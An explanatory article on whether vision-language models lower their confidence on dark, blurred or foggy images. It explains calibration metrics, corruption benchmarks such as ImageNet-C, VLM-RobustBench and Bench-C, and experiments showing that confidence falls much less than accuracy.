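# How vision-language models report uncertainty on degraded images in safety-critical use

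## How can a model signal that an image is too poor to read, and how is that signal judged?

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text and answers in text. People use such models to describe photographs to blind users, draft readings of medical scans and inspect objects. Pictures in practice are often worse than those in test sets because of shaky hands, compression by messaging apps, fog and darkness. A picture that has lost information in this way is a degraded image. The danger is that the model gives a wrong answer with no sign of doubt. Driver-assistance cameras raise the same problem, but many of them feed vision networks that output detections rather than conversational text, so a finding about one kind of system needs separate evidence before it applies to the other.

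*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, on 100 photographs of food. For each photograph, the model chose which of four dishes it showed and gave a confidence between 0 and 100. On the clear photographs, it got 99 right, with an average confidence of about 90. After software cut the brightness of the same photographs to 15% and added noise, it got 22 right, where guessing would get about 25, but its average confidence was still 87.

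The figure of 22 needs some caution. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), a follow-up dated one day later, reports 60 right for the same model at the same darkness, which is still well below 87. The follow-up used newly chosen prompts and gave credit to bare replies that ignored the requested format, so part of the collapse may come from scoring.

### From pixels to an answer

The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes three parts of a vision-language model: a visual encoder that turns the image into a list of vectors called visual tokens, a language model, and a connection that lets the language model use those tokens. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 square patches and computes a vector for each. It then averages neighbouring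 vectors until 256 are left, so each visual token stands for a square of 56 by 56 pixels. These tokens go into the prompt next to the words of the question.

The language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the image and question $x$ and the tokens $y$ so far:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\,x)$$

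A completely black frame produces 256 visual tokens, just as a sharp one does, and the probabilities at each step add up to one whatever the image contains. The model therefore always gives some answer. When the visual tokens carry little information, the wording of the question and patterns in the training data still make some answers more likely than others. This tendency is called the language prior. The architecture does not force the probabilities to even out when the image is empty, so whether they do depends on training.

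### What each kind of degradation removes

Most experiments use corruptions, which are degradations that software applies to a clean image at graded severities. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) set the pattern with fifteen types, each at five severities, in four families (noise, blur, weather and digital). These families are rough, and *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) puts the four "digital" corruptions (contrast, JPEG compression, pixelation and elastic warping) into four separate groups. Causes matter more than families here because each cause destroys something different.

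Blur mixes every pixel with its neighbours. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) distinguishes motion blur, which smears objects along the direction of movement between camera and scene, from defocus blur, which spreads out points away from the distance of sharp focus. *CoRE-UIR* (2026) models motion blur as a convolution, $Y = h * I$, where $I$ is the clean image and $h$ describes the path of the movement. Large shapes and colours survive, but detail finer than the width of $h$, such as lettering and hairline cracks, is mostly lost.

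Noise adds random variation to each pixel. Some of it comes from the electronics. Some comes from light itself, which arrives in discrete photons, and this part explains why darkness is so damaging. *SpaceDG* (2026) simulates a dark photograph as

$$I_{\text{noisy}} \sim \mathcal{P}\!\left(\frac{e\,I_{\text{lin}}}{k}\right)k+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_{\text{read}}^2)$$

where $e$ is the exposure, far below 1, $\mathcal{P}$ is the Poisson distribution of photon counts, $k$ is the gain of the sensor and $\sigma_{\text{read}}$ is the electronic noise. A Poisson count of $N$ photons fluctuates by about $\sqrt{N}$. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons is therefore uncertain by 1%, one that collects 100 by 10%, and one that collects 4 by half its value. Brightening the picture afterwards amplifies the fluctuation along with the signal.

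A photograph taken in the dark differs from one darkened by software. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) points out that darkening a normally exposed photograph in software mostly preserves what the camera captured. Some gradation is lost, because multiplying brightness by 0.15 reduces the 256 levels of an ordinary image file to about 39. Ferdous's dark photographs were made this way, with noise added, and a night photograph from a real phone could be easier or harder to read.

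Glare removes detail from the brightest parts of an image. A sensor stores everything brighter than its maximum value as the same white, and *SpaceDG* describes this step as irreversible. Tripling a picture's brightness in software likewise turns every region above a third of the full range the same white.

Fog reduces contrast more for distant objects than for nearby ones. In the standard scattering model, the camera receives $I(x)=J(x)\,t(x)+A\,(1-t(x))$, where $J$ is the clear scene, $A$ is the grey light of the fog, and $t$ is the share of the scene's light that gets through, which falls exponentially with distance. At $t=0.05$, a difference of 100 brightness levels between a pedestrian and the road shrinks to 5, about the size of the sensor noise. Nearby objects in the same frame may still look clear.

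JPEG compression divides an image into small blocks and rounds off the fine variation in each, which removes texture and can add false edges where blocks meet. Low resolution leaves too few pixels on the object. Dirt on a lens hides only part of the view.

Whether an image is too poor to read depends on the question. Blur can make a car's number plate unreadable while leaving its colour visible.

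### Missing evidence and missing knowledge

*FUSE* (2026) defines two kinds of uncertainty in vision-language models. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the input, while epistemic uncertainty comes from weak knowledge in the model or from inputs unlike its training data. A practical way to tell them apart is to ask what would reduce them. If a model is unsure about a common dish photographed in near darkness, a better photograph would help. If it is unsure about a rare regional dish photographed in perfect light, it needs better training, because another photograph of the same plate would add nothing.

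Degraded images tend to raise both the uncertainty that comes from missing detail and the uncertainty that comes from the model's limits, since foggy and dark pictures are also rarer in training data. On the darkest photographs in Ferdous's follow-up, the small model got 60 right and a larger model of the same family got 80. The larger model therefore got at least 20 pictures right that the small one misread. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, but the others still contained enough evidence for a correct answer, and the small model could not use it.

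Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, formalizes the missing-evidence side by proposing that confidence $c$ should satisfy $c \le \zeta(e)$, where the warrant $\zeta(e)$ is the best accuracy any method could reach from the evidence $e$. If a photograph is black and four dishes are equally likely, $\zeta$ is 0.25, so a stated confidence of 87% is unjustified even when the guess is right. Ortiz doesn't build a system that enforces the bound, and nobody can compute $\zeta$ exactly for real photographs. Researchers estimate it indirectly by measuring how often answers are right at each level of degradation. This accuracy depends on the model's ability as well as the evidence, so it gives only a lower bound on $\zeta$.

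### Four ways to read a model's uncertainty

**Internal confidence** is the probability that the model assigns to its own answer. Ferdous computes it as the average over the $T$ tokens of the answer:

$$c_{\text{int}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\,x)$$

The choice of average affects the score. For three tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.95 and 0.30, this formula, an arithmetic mean, gives 0.75. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the geometric mean, which gives 0.66 because a single low probability lowers it more. For multiple-choice questions, Ortiz takes the probabilities of the letters A to E, rescales them to add up to one, and uses the largest. All these versions need the model's output probabilities, which some companies do not provide.

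**Stated confidence**, which papers call verbalized confidence, is the number a model writes when a prompt asks how confident it is. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that it takes almost no extra computation, ordinary users understand it, and it works with models that exchange only text. But the number is itself generated text, and it changes with the wording of the request. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) put the same questions to five text-only models in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, a choice among five verbal labels, and an option to pass under a scoring rule that penalised errors. The highest rank correlation between any two formats was 0.25, and one was slightly negative. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or above, and in 26.8%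 of those cases the same model passed when it had the option. The study used no images, so it suggests a risk for vision-language models but doesn't measure it. Some models rarely give a number at all. SmolVLM, the other small model in Ferdous's first study, gave one in only one of fifteen pilot attempts.

**Agreement among repeated samples** can signal uncertainty without the model having to report a number. An evaluator asks the same question several times with random sampling switched on, groups the replies that mean the same, and measures how much they vary. A common measure is semantic entropy, $H=-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of replies in group $k$. Ten identical replies give $H=0$, while five replies of "pouch", three of "bag" and two of "pocket" give about 1.03. The method has a particular weakness with images because repeated sampling varies the choice of words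 but not the encoding of the image, so a biased encoding skews every reply the same way. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a photograph of a bag. The model answered "pouch" every time, and the low entropy looked like certainty. When Ta and colleagues altered the image slightly between samples, the model gave differing replies.

**Abstention** means declining to answer, for example by writing that the image is too unclear. Models sometimes do this unprompted. *Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) reports that GPT-4V, shown a picture of sheep under heavy noise, replied that specifics were hard to discern. Claude, asked where a photograph of a bridge was taken, named the right bridge in Kyoto with 90% confidence when the image was sharp. It kept answering as the blur increased, giving "Kyoto" at 80, 75 and 70%,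 then Lake Como in Italy at 75%, and finally just "Lake" at 60%. Giving a vaguer answer is a sort of partial abstention, and Claude's confidence did fall overall. But a cut-off at 72% would have rejected the correct answer of Kyoto at 70% and accepted the wrong answer of Lake Como at 75%.

Abstention can also come from the software around the model. Ortiz's system withholds any answer whose confidence is missing or below a threshold, and does not use the model's own "abstain" field, so the designer controls how often the system declines. Answering only above a threshold, and otherwise giving no answer or passing the case to a person, is called selective prediction. Its value depends entirely on the quality of the confidence signal.

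### How to score a signal

Suppose a model gives $n$ answers. Answer $i$ has confidence $c_i$, and $z_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A signal has good calibration if answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other level. The usual summary is the **expected calibration error (ECE)**. One sorts the answers into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ of similar confidence, often ten of them, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence:

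$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The **Brier score** skips the bins and takes the squared error of each answer:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-z_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both the Brier score and ECE. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability of being right. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, as *JUCAL* (2026) notes, and a classifier that ignores its input can bring it to zero. Ghosh and colleagues use a decomposition from weather forecasting to show what the Brier score adds. The score equals reliability (a squared calibration error) minus resolution (how far the signal separates likely successes from likely failures) plus a term for the overall difficulty of the task, and ECE captures only the reliability part.

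**Error-detection AUROC** measures separation directly. It is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. With $n_+$ correct and $n_-$ wrong answers,

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{\#\{c^+>c^-\}+\tfrac12\,\#\{c^+=c^-\}}{n_+\,n_-}$$

where the counts run over all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. A value of 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect. The half credit for ties, which Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, include in their definition, sounds like a technicality. But stated confidences pile up on a few round numbers, and ties are everywhere. The formula printed in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) counts only strict wins; taken literally, it would give a constant signal 0 where the half-credit version gives 0.5.

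For selective prediction with threshold $\tau$, let $A_\tau$ be the set of answers with confidence of at least $\tau$. **Coverage** is the share of cases answered, and **selective risk** is the error rate among them:

$$\text{Coverage}(\tau)=\frac{|A_\tau|}{n},\qquad \text{Risk}(\tau)=\frac{\text{errors in }A_\tau}{|A_\tau|}$$

Raising $\tau$ should lower both. How to pick $\tau$ is a separate problem, which depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer.

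### One hundred clear images and one hundred dark ones

An invented example shows how these numbers can differ. A model answers one question about each of 100 clear images and gets 95 right. It answers the same question about each of 100 dark images and gets 25 right. In total, 120 answers are right and 80 are wrong.

Suppose first that the model's confidence is always 0.90. On the clear images the ECE is $|0.95-0.90|=0.05$, which most people would call good. On the dark images it is $|0.25-0.90|=0.65$. All 200 answers fall into the same bin, which has an accuracy of 0.60, so the overall ECE is $|0.60-0.90|=0.30$. Right and wrong answers have the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5. A confidence threshold of 0.8 accepts all 200 answers, 80 of which are wrong, so the selective risk is 40%.

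Now let the confidence be 0.90 on clear images and 0.30 on dark ones. The clear images still give an ECE of 0.05. The dark ones give $|0.25-0.30|=0.05$, and so does the whole set. For the AUROC there are $120\times80=9{,}600$ pairs:

- In $95\times75=7{,}125$ pairs the correct answer comes from a clear image and the wrong one from a dark image, and the correct answer has the higher confidence.
- In $95\times5+25\times75=2{,}350$ pairs both answers come from the same kind of image, and they tie.
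- In the remaining $25\times5=125$ pairs the wrong answer has the higher confidence.

The AUROC is therefore $(7{,}125+1{,}175)/9{,}600\approx0.86$. With a threshold of 0.8, the model now answers the 100 clear images and none of the dark ones, which is half the cases, at 5% risk. It also withholds 25 correct answers about dark images.

The table adds a confidence fixed at 0.60, the model's overall accuracy.

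| | Always 0.90 | 0.90 clear, 0.30 dark | Always 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, clear images | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| ECE, dark images | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| ECE, all images | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Brier score, all images | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| AUROC, all images | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.5 |
| Coverage at threshold 0.8 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Selective risk at threshold 0.8 | 40% | 5% | no answers |

Testing only on clear images cannot distinguish a confidence signal that is always 0.90 from one that drops in the dark. Both are 0.90 on every clear image, so they get the same score on any metric. A low expected calibration error (ECE) on these images means that 0.90 is close to the model's accuracy on them. It doesn't measure how the signal changes in poor light or whether the signal can identify errors.

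The constant 0.60 is worse than it looks in the third row. Its ECE is perfect only because it is underconfident on clear images and overconfident on dark ones, and the two errors cancel. This is a reason to compute ECE separately for each level of degradation. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) show more generally, in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, that constant confidence equal to overall accuracy always yields zero ECE and never separates right answers from wrong ones. Real signals come close to this pattern. In Ferdous's follow-up, the small model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.011 and an AUROC of 0.56, while its internal confidence on the same answers had an ECE of 0.053 and an AUROC of 0.95. Ranking the two by ECE would favor stated confidence, even though it barely separates right answers from wrong ones.

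AUROC can mislead because it depends on which images are included. The 0.86 in the example comes entirely from telling clear images from dark ones, which a light meter could also do. Among the dark images alone, the signal is constant and its AUROC is 0.5, so it cannot identify the 25 answers worth keeping. Ferdous reports AUROC separately for each type and severity of degradation. By that measure, a signal that only tracked image quality would look worthless, although it would prevent most of the errors in the example. A comparison between studies therefore has to check whether each one calculated AUROC on pooled images or separately for each kind of degradation.

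AUROC also ignores the scale of the signal's values. A signal that gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.97 to every wrong one has a perfect AUROC of 1, but a threshold of 0.8 would still accept every error. A deployed system usually has one threshold, set on ordinary images. The most practical test is therefore to fix the threshold on clean images, apply it unchanged to degraded ones, and count the errors it accepts, as Ferdous does in the follow-up.

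### What appropriate uncertainty would look like

A model's stated confidence should fall in line with the loss of evidence for the question at hand, which may be nothing for the colour of a car and nearly total for its number plate. Ortiz cut videos from as many as 18 frames to 6 and treated the result as a failure because stated confidence dropped by only about 3% when two thirds of the frames were gone. That standard is too strict, because the error rate across all answers rose from 23.6% to 27.4%, so the missing frames made no difference to most of the questions. A proportional drop in confidence would have made the model badly underconfident. Confidence should stay high on legible images, since a model that doubts everything is useless even though it makes few confident errors.

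Confidence also has to drop in time. As an image gradually degrades, confidence should begin to fall at the severity where accuracy begins to fall. A warning that appears only when the frame is black adds nothing to what the user already knows. For a single photograph, the warning has to come before anyone acts on the answer, while a blind user can still take another picture or a radiographer can still repeat the exposure. For a moving camera, the timing is a matter of seconds. A car at 108 km/h covers 30 metres per second, so a driver who needs three seconds to look up and take over travels 90 metres in that time. The signal has to reflect the fog before those 90 metres begin.

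## What do benchmarks of corrupted images measure, and what do they miss?

To find the point at which a model starts to fail, researchers need the same image at several known levels of corruption, and they need the right answer. Everyday photographs rarely come with either, so researchers usually take a test set that people have already labelled, corrupt its images, ask the model the same questions again and compare its new score with its score on the clean images.

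For ImageNet-C, the origin of the five-level scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich applied their fifteen corruptions to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, so every image has 75 altered versions. The systems they tested were classifiers, which output a category and no text. For each corruption $c$, they added up a classifier's error rates $E_{s,c}$ over the five severities and divided the sum by that of AlexNet, an older network that served as the yardstick:

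$$\text{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Dividing by AlexNet's error makes hard and easy corruptions comparable, but a classifier can improve its score just by being better at clean images. Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 44% of clean images and 80% of foggy ones, and a newer network misclassifies 24% and 60%. The newer network's corruption error is 60/80, or 75%, although fog raises both networks' error rates by 36 points. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative version that subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. ResNet-50, a much more accurate network than AlexNet, had a mean corruption error of 76.7% against AlexNet's 100%, but it had no advantage on the relative version.

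These scores did not include confidence. Hendrycks and Dietterich decided against using predicted probabilities for a companion set of slowly changing image sequences, because classifiers differ in calibration. Most later benchmarks also record only whether the answer is right.

### Vision-language models under 133 alterations

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) extended the method to vision-language models with 49 types of alteration. It applied 42 of them at three severities and the other seven, such as turning the picture upside down, as on/off changes, for a total of 133 settings. It used existing multiple-choice questions, 869 from MMBench, which mostly depend on the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which need more subject knowledge and reasoning. The conference version covers 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, but the detailed figures below come from an earlier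 version and cover nine open models.

Saxena and colleagues conclude that the visible severity of a corruption is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model loses. The table gives the accuracy loss on MMBench, in percentage points, averaged over three Qwen3-VL models.

| Corruption | Settings (low, middle, high) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | smoothing width 0.5, 0.9, 1.3 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
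| Enlargement | factor 1.5, 3, 6 | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 |
| Zoom blur | zoom 0.02, 0.06, 0.10 | 0.6 | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| JPEG compression | quality 80, 50, 20 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, lowered the nine models' scores by an average of 8.1 points at its mildest setting, while cutting brightness to a tenth lowered them by 1.6. The largest drop was 33.9 points, for Molmo2-8B on images enlarged sixfold. Saxena and colleagues present this number next to their finding about mild distortions, but it comes from the highest severity setting. At low severity, no corruption lowered any model's score by more than 10.8 points.

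Within a single type of corruption, severity predicts accuracy loss better than the headline suggests. On MMBench, the rank correlation between severity and loss averages 0.71, and the number of cases with a loss above 10 points rises from 2 at low severity to 9 and then 38, out of 378 at each level. On MMMU-Pro, the correlation is only 0.34. Saxena and colleagues also find that a milder setting does more harm than a harsher one in 30% of the series on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. They argue that these reversals are real because every run is deterministic, but the results still depend on which questions happen to be in the sample, and many reversals may be tiny. In the JPEG row, the best and worst settings differ by about one question in 869.

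The reversal for glass blur is too large and too common across models to dismiss like this. In the listed settings, only the width of the smoothing changes between levels, so the "high" version may partly smooth over the displaced pixels that confuse the model. If so, the reversal comes from a wrong severity label rather than strange behavior by the model.

Some of the alterations remove no information. Turning the picture upside down lowered accuracy by 10.3 points on average, and inverting its colours lowered it by 10.1. Enlargement doesn't in itself remove detail either. Saxena and colleagues suspect that such changes disturb the small patches into which the encoder divides an image. A drop in accuracy can therefore come from missing evidence or from a model that cannot use evidence in an unfamiliar form, and the two can't be told apart from the score. A few of the losses may not be errors,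 because a horizontal flip changes the correct answer to a question about what stands on the left, but the answer key stays the same.

The effect of a corruption also depends on the question. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MLLM-IC to measure this. The benchmark covers 40 corruption types and 34 low-level abilities, so a tester can see which abilities a given corruption harms instead of getting one average.

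### Questions that need no image

A model can look robust to image corruption because it hardly uses the image. Saxena and colleagues tested this by removing the images. Accuracy on MMBench fell by 46.7 points on average, from about 88% to about 41%. On MMMU-Pro it fell by only 11.9 points, from about 36% to 24%, which is still well above the 10% expected from random guessing among ten options.

They call this difference the visual gain and express the loss from a corruption as a share of it:

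$$\text{RCE}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{no image}}}\times100\%$$

The smallest Qwen3-VL model shows why the adjustment matters. Its visual gain on MMMU-Pro is only 7.1 points, and 74% of the 133 alterations raised its score, so by accuracy alone it would seem almost unaffected by bad images. But strong elastic warping lowered its score by 7.4 points, only one or two questions more than removing the image did.

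A model that scores higher on clean images has more points to lose when the images are corrupted, so ranking models by points lost can favour the weaker one. On MMMU-Pro, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 35.2% when it answered directly and lost at most 9.0 points to corruption. The "thinking" version, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 50.0% and lost up to 23.1 points.

### Bench-C: choosing questions that react

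*Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025; originally under a different title) introduces Bench-C, which addresses both insensitive questions and missing confidence. Bench-C started with 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six existing benchmarks, with the images degraded by 19 corruptions at five severities. Three small models answered every version.

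For each question and corruption, Sui and colleagues measured how much a model's answer varied over the five severities. If option $k$ appears with frequency $\pi_k$ among the five answers and there are $K$ options, the variation is

$$G=\frac{K}{K-1}\Bigl(1-\sum_k \pi_k^2\Bigr)$$

Five identical answers give $G=0$. With four options, the answers A, A, A, B, C give $\tfrac43(1-0.44)\approx0.75$. They kept the 1,750 questions on which each of the three models gave more than one answer. To avoid near-duplicates, they then added a score for how much the image and question differ from those already chosen, and kept the questions with an above-average total. This left 849 questions and 80,655 degraded versions.

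The formula compares the degraded versions only with each other, so if a corruption changes the answer at the mildest level and the new answer then stays the same, $G$ is zero for that corruption even though the answer changed. The selection also made questions about charts, maps and web pages more common and questions about driving rarer. Sui and colleagues say that the results describe kinds of failure, not how often failures occur.

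### The Robustness Alignment Score

For each question, Sui and colleagues compare the probabilities $p_k$ that the model gives to the options on the clean image and on the degraded one. They use two quantities. Uncertainty is the normalized entropy, which is 0 when all the probability is on one option and 1 when it is spread evenly. Misalignment is the gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

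$$S=\frac{-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k}{\ln K},\qquad C=\bigl|z-\max_k p_k\bigr|$$

Let $\Delta S$ and $\Delta C$ be the changes from the clean image to the degraded one, and let $[x]_+$ be $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) is

$$\text{RAS}=-\Delta C-[\Delta C]_+[-\Delta S]_+-[\Delta S]_+[-\Delta C]_+$$

The first term rewards better alignment. The second adds a penalty when the model becomes more certain while its alignment gets worse, and the third reduces the reward when alignment improves but the model becomes less certain. The score ranges from −2 to 1.

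In an invented example, a model answers a four-option question correctly on the clean image, with 0.70 confidence in its answer and 0.10 in each of the other options. The table shows three possible results on the degraded image, with the remaining probability split evenly.

| Answer on the degraded image | $\Delta C$ | $\Delta S$ | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, confidence 0.90 | +0.60 | −0.36 | −0.82 |
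| Wrong, confidence 0.40 | +0.10 | +0.28 | −0.10 |
| Right, confidence 0.40 | +0.30 | +0.28 | −0.30 |

The score penalizes the confident error heavily, as it should. The bottom row is harder to defend. When the image is nearly unreadable, 0.40 is a sensible confidence, but a model with that confidence scores worse if it still picks the right option than if it switches to a wrong one. This happens because $C$ is an absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule. A model with an 80% chance of being right has an expected $C$ of 0.32 if its confidence is 0.80, and only 0.20 if its confidence is 1. The overconfidence penalty reduces the benefit of overstating confidence but doesn't always remove it.

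RAS adds little to accuracy as a way of ranking models, since the two measures have a correlation of 0.97 across the 13 open models that Sui and colleagues tested. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest clean accuracy, the largest loss and the worst RAS. The breakdown behind the score is more informative because it separates changes in each direction. Across all models and settings, 12.0% of answers went from right to wrong and 4.8% from wrong to right, for a net loss of about 7 points. Both kinds of change increased with severity. Sui and colleagues attribute the gains to instability, which is plausible because any disturbance that reshuffles answers will turn some wrong ones right.

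Their figures can also be used to estimate how confident the models were in their new errors. For answers that went from right to wrong, $C$ rose by 0.679 on average. For these answers, $C$ is one minus the confidence on the clean image and the confidence itself on the degraded image, so the two average confidences add up to 1.679. Neither can exceed 1, so the models' average internal confidence in their new wrong answers was at least 0.679. Sui and colleagues warn that these probabilities are not comparable between model families, but this average is well above the 0.25 of an even guess among four options.

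### The strongest models

None of the 13 models on Bench-C is a leading commercial system, and the method needs the probability a model assigns to each answer option, which such systems often don't provide. *RoboStressBench* (2026) tests 16 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on scenes in which robots operate, under 16 kinds of visual stress such as darkness. GPT-5.5 got 46.2% right overall, and between 21.8% and 65.9% depending on the kind of stress. These scores measure accuracy under stress, not the drop from accuracy on clean images, so hard questions may explain some of the errors.

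In tests, late-2026 models still made visual errors on images that had not been deliberately degraded. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and close variants of a task. The highest score on this stricter measure was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

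Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. The 73% depends on the mix of tasks, and Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in trials. It is not an error rate for ordinary photographs. Still, it suggests that perception is the main weakness of models that otherwise make few elementary mistakes.

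*HumanSightBench* (2026) breaks perception into 21 abilities and finds much lower scores. GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of the abilities. Accuracy at counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, and the best score for recognising text was 45.3%. Every model failed on 37.2% of the text questions. Such low scores complicate any corruption test, because a small drop in accuracy may mean that the model was already failing on the clear images.

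### What a severity level stands for

The severity levels 1 to 5 have no physical unit. Saxena and colleagues define their strongest Gaussian blur as a radius of 2.5 pixels, which is a lot in a small web image. If the same blur is applied to a phone photograph 4,000 pixels wide, it covers only about half a pixel once the photograph is shrunk to the 896 pixels that Gemma 3's encoder takes. Saxena and colleagues set fog by opacity, from 0.2 to 1.0, which a driver cannot convert into the distance at which a pedestrian disappears. Hendrycks and Dietterich generate a different fog cloud for each image and grade its strength from 1 to 5, not by visibility in metres.

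Two corruptions at the same severity level may not do equal harm either. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that Gaussian noise noticeably lowers the accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, from level 3, while shot noise (random variation in the number of photons a sensor counts) does so only from level 4. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as an average over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the real world, but their summary score weights all corruptions equally, so frosted glass counts as much as poor focus. A hospital or a car maker would need its own weights, and researchers have built separate benchmarks for medical images (MedQ-Deg), driving (DriveBench) and reading text (OCR-Robust).

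Real images also combine several kinds of damage. A phone photograph taken at night can have photon noise and motion blur, then go through the camera's noise reduction and a messaging app's compression. Sui and colleagues apply one corruption at a time so that they can trace each effect to its cause, and they list mixed distortions and compression chains among Bench-C's omissions. Comparing clean and degraded versions is much harder with natural photographs, because someone has to take the same picture twice or establish the right answer another way.

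*SwordBench* leaves out level 5 of ImageNet-C, the highest severity, because the damage often hides the object. A benchmark that includes these images still scores answers against the original label, so it counts errors where no method could have known the answer and the best reply would be to decline. The usual multiple-choice format doesn't allow a model to decline. Saxena and colleagues told the models to reply with only the letter of the correct option, without explanation, and Bench-C considers only the probabilities of the listed options. A model that replied that the image was too blurred to tell would score zero, the same as one that confidently named the wrong object.

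## Does a model's confidence fall as the image gets worse?

In most experiments, confidence falls much less than accuracy, and in some it hardly moves. But models differ, stated and internal confidence can behave differently in the same model, and most of the detailed evidence comes from small open models.

### Three commercial models from 2024

An early experiment, *Know What You do Not Know*, tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, which newer models have since replaced. Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro asked each model 36 easy questions about everyday photographs, 29 hard ones about scenes in Japan, and 13 that involved counting. They repeated every question with the image degraded by Gaussian noise, defocus blur or JPEG compression, each at five severities, and collected more than 3,700 answers. The companies did not provide output probabilities, so the researchers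 used the confidence the models stated.

On the easy questions, average confidence was higher than accuracy for every model at every severity. As the images got worse, accuracy slipped while confidence stayed fairly stable, so the expected calibration error (ECE) grew, most under noise and only slightly under blur and compression. On the hard questions, ECE grew clearly under all three. When asked what was on a sheep, GPT-4 Vision correctly named the tag on its ear with 95% confidence. At the second noise level, it answered with the same confidence that there was nothing unusual.

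For the counting questions, the models gave a range that was supposed to contain the true number 95% of the time. In most conditions, fewer than 25% of the ranges contained it. Corruption made no clear difference because the models were already failing on the clean images.

With 36 questions, a single answer changes accuracy by almost 3 percentage points, so the individual curves are rough. Borszukovszki and colleagues excluded refusals from both accuracy and confidence, which means the calibration error covers only the images for which a model gave an answer. GPT-4 Vision had the best calibration but also refused much more often than the other models on the hard questions, so part of its advantage may come from excluding the worst images. Those refusals still benefit users, since a refusal does less harm than a confident error.

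### Stated and internal confidence in small models

Open models let researchers compare both kinds of confidence on the same answers. Ferdous tested Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, each with about 2 billion parameters, on the 100 food photographs under six degradations that imitate phone cameras: compression, motion blur, low light, glare, tilt, and shrinking then enlarging. Each degradation was applied at three severities. With the clean originals, this gave 19 conditions and 3,800 predictions.

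Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. This was close to its accuracy in most conditions, since accuracy was at least 87% in all of them except severe low light, where it fell to 22%. But in most conditions, stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Internal confidence separated them much better, with an error-detection AUROC between 0.82 and 0.99 outside severe low light. In severe low light, internal confidence fell by only 0.06 on average, and its AUROC was 0.62, with a 95% interval that includes 0.5.

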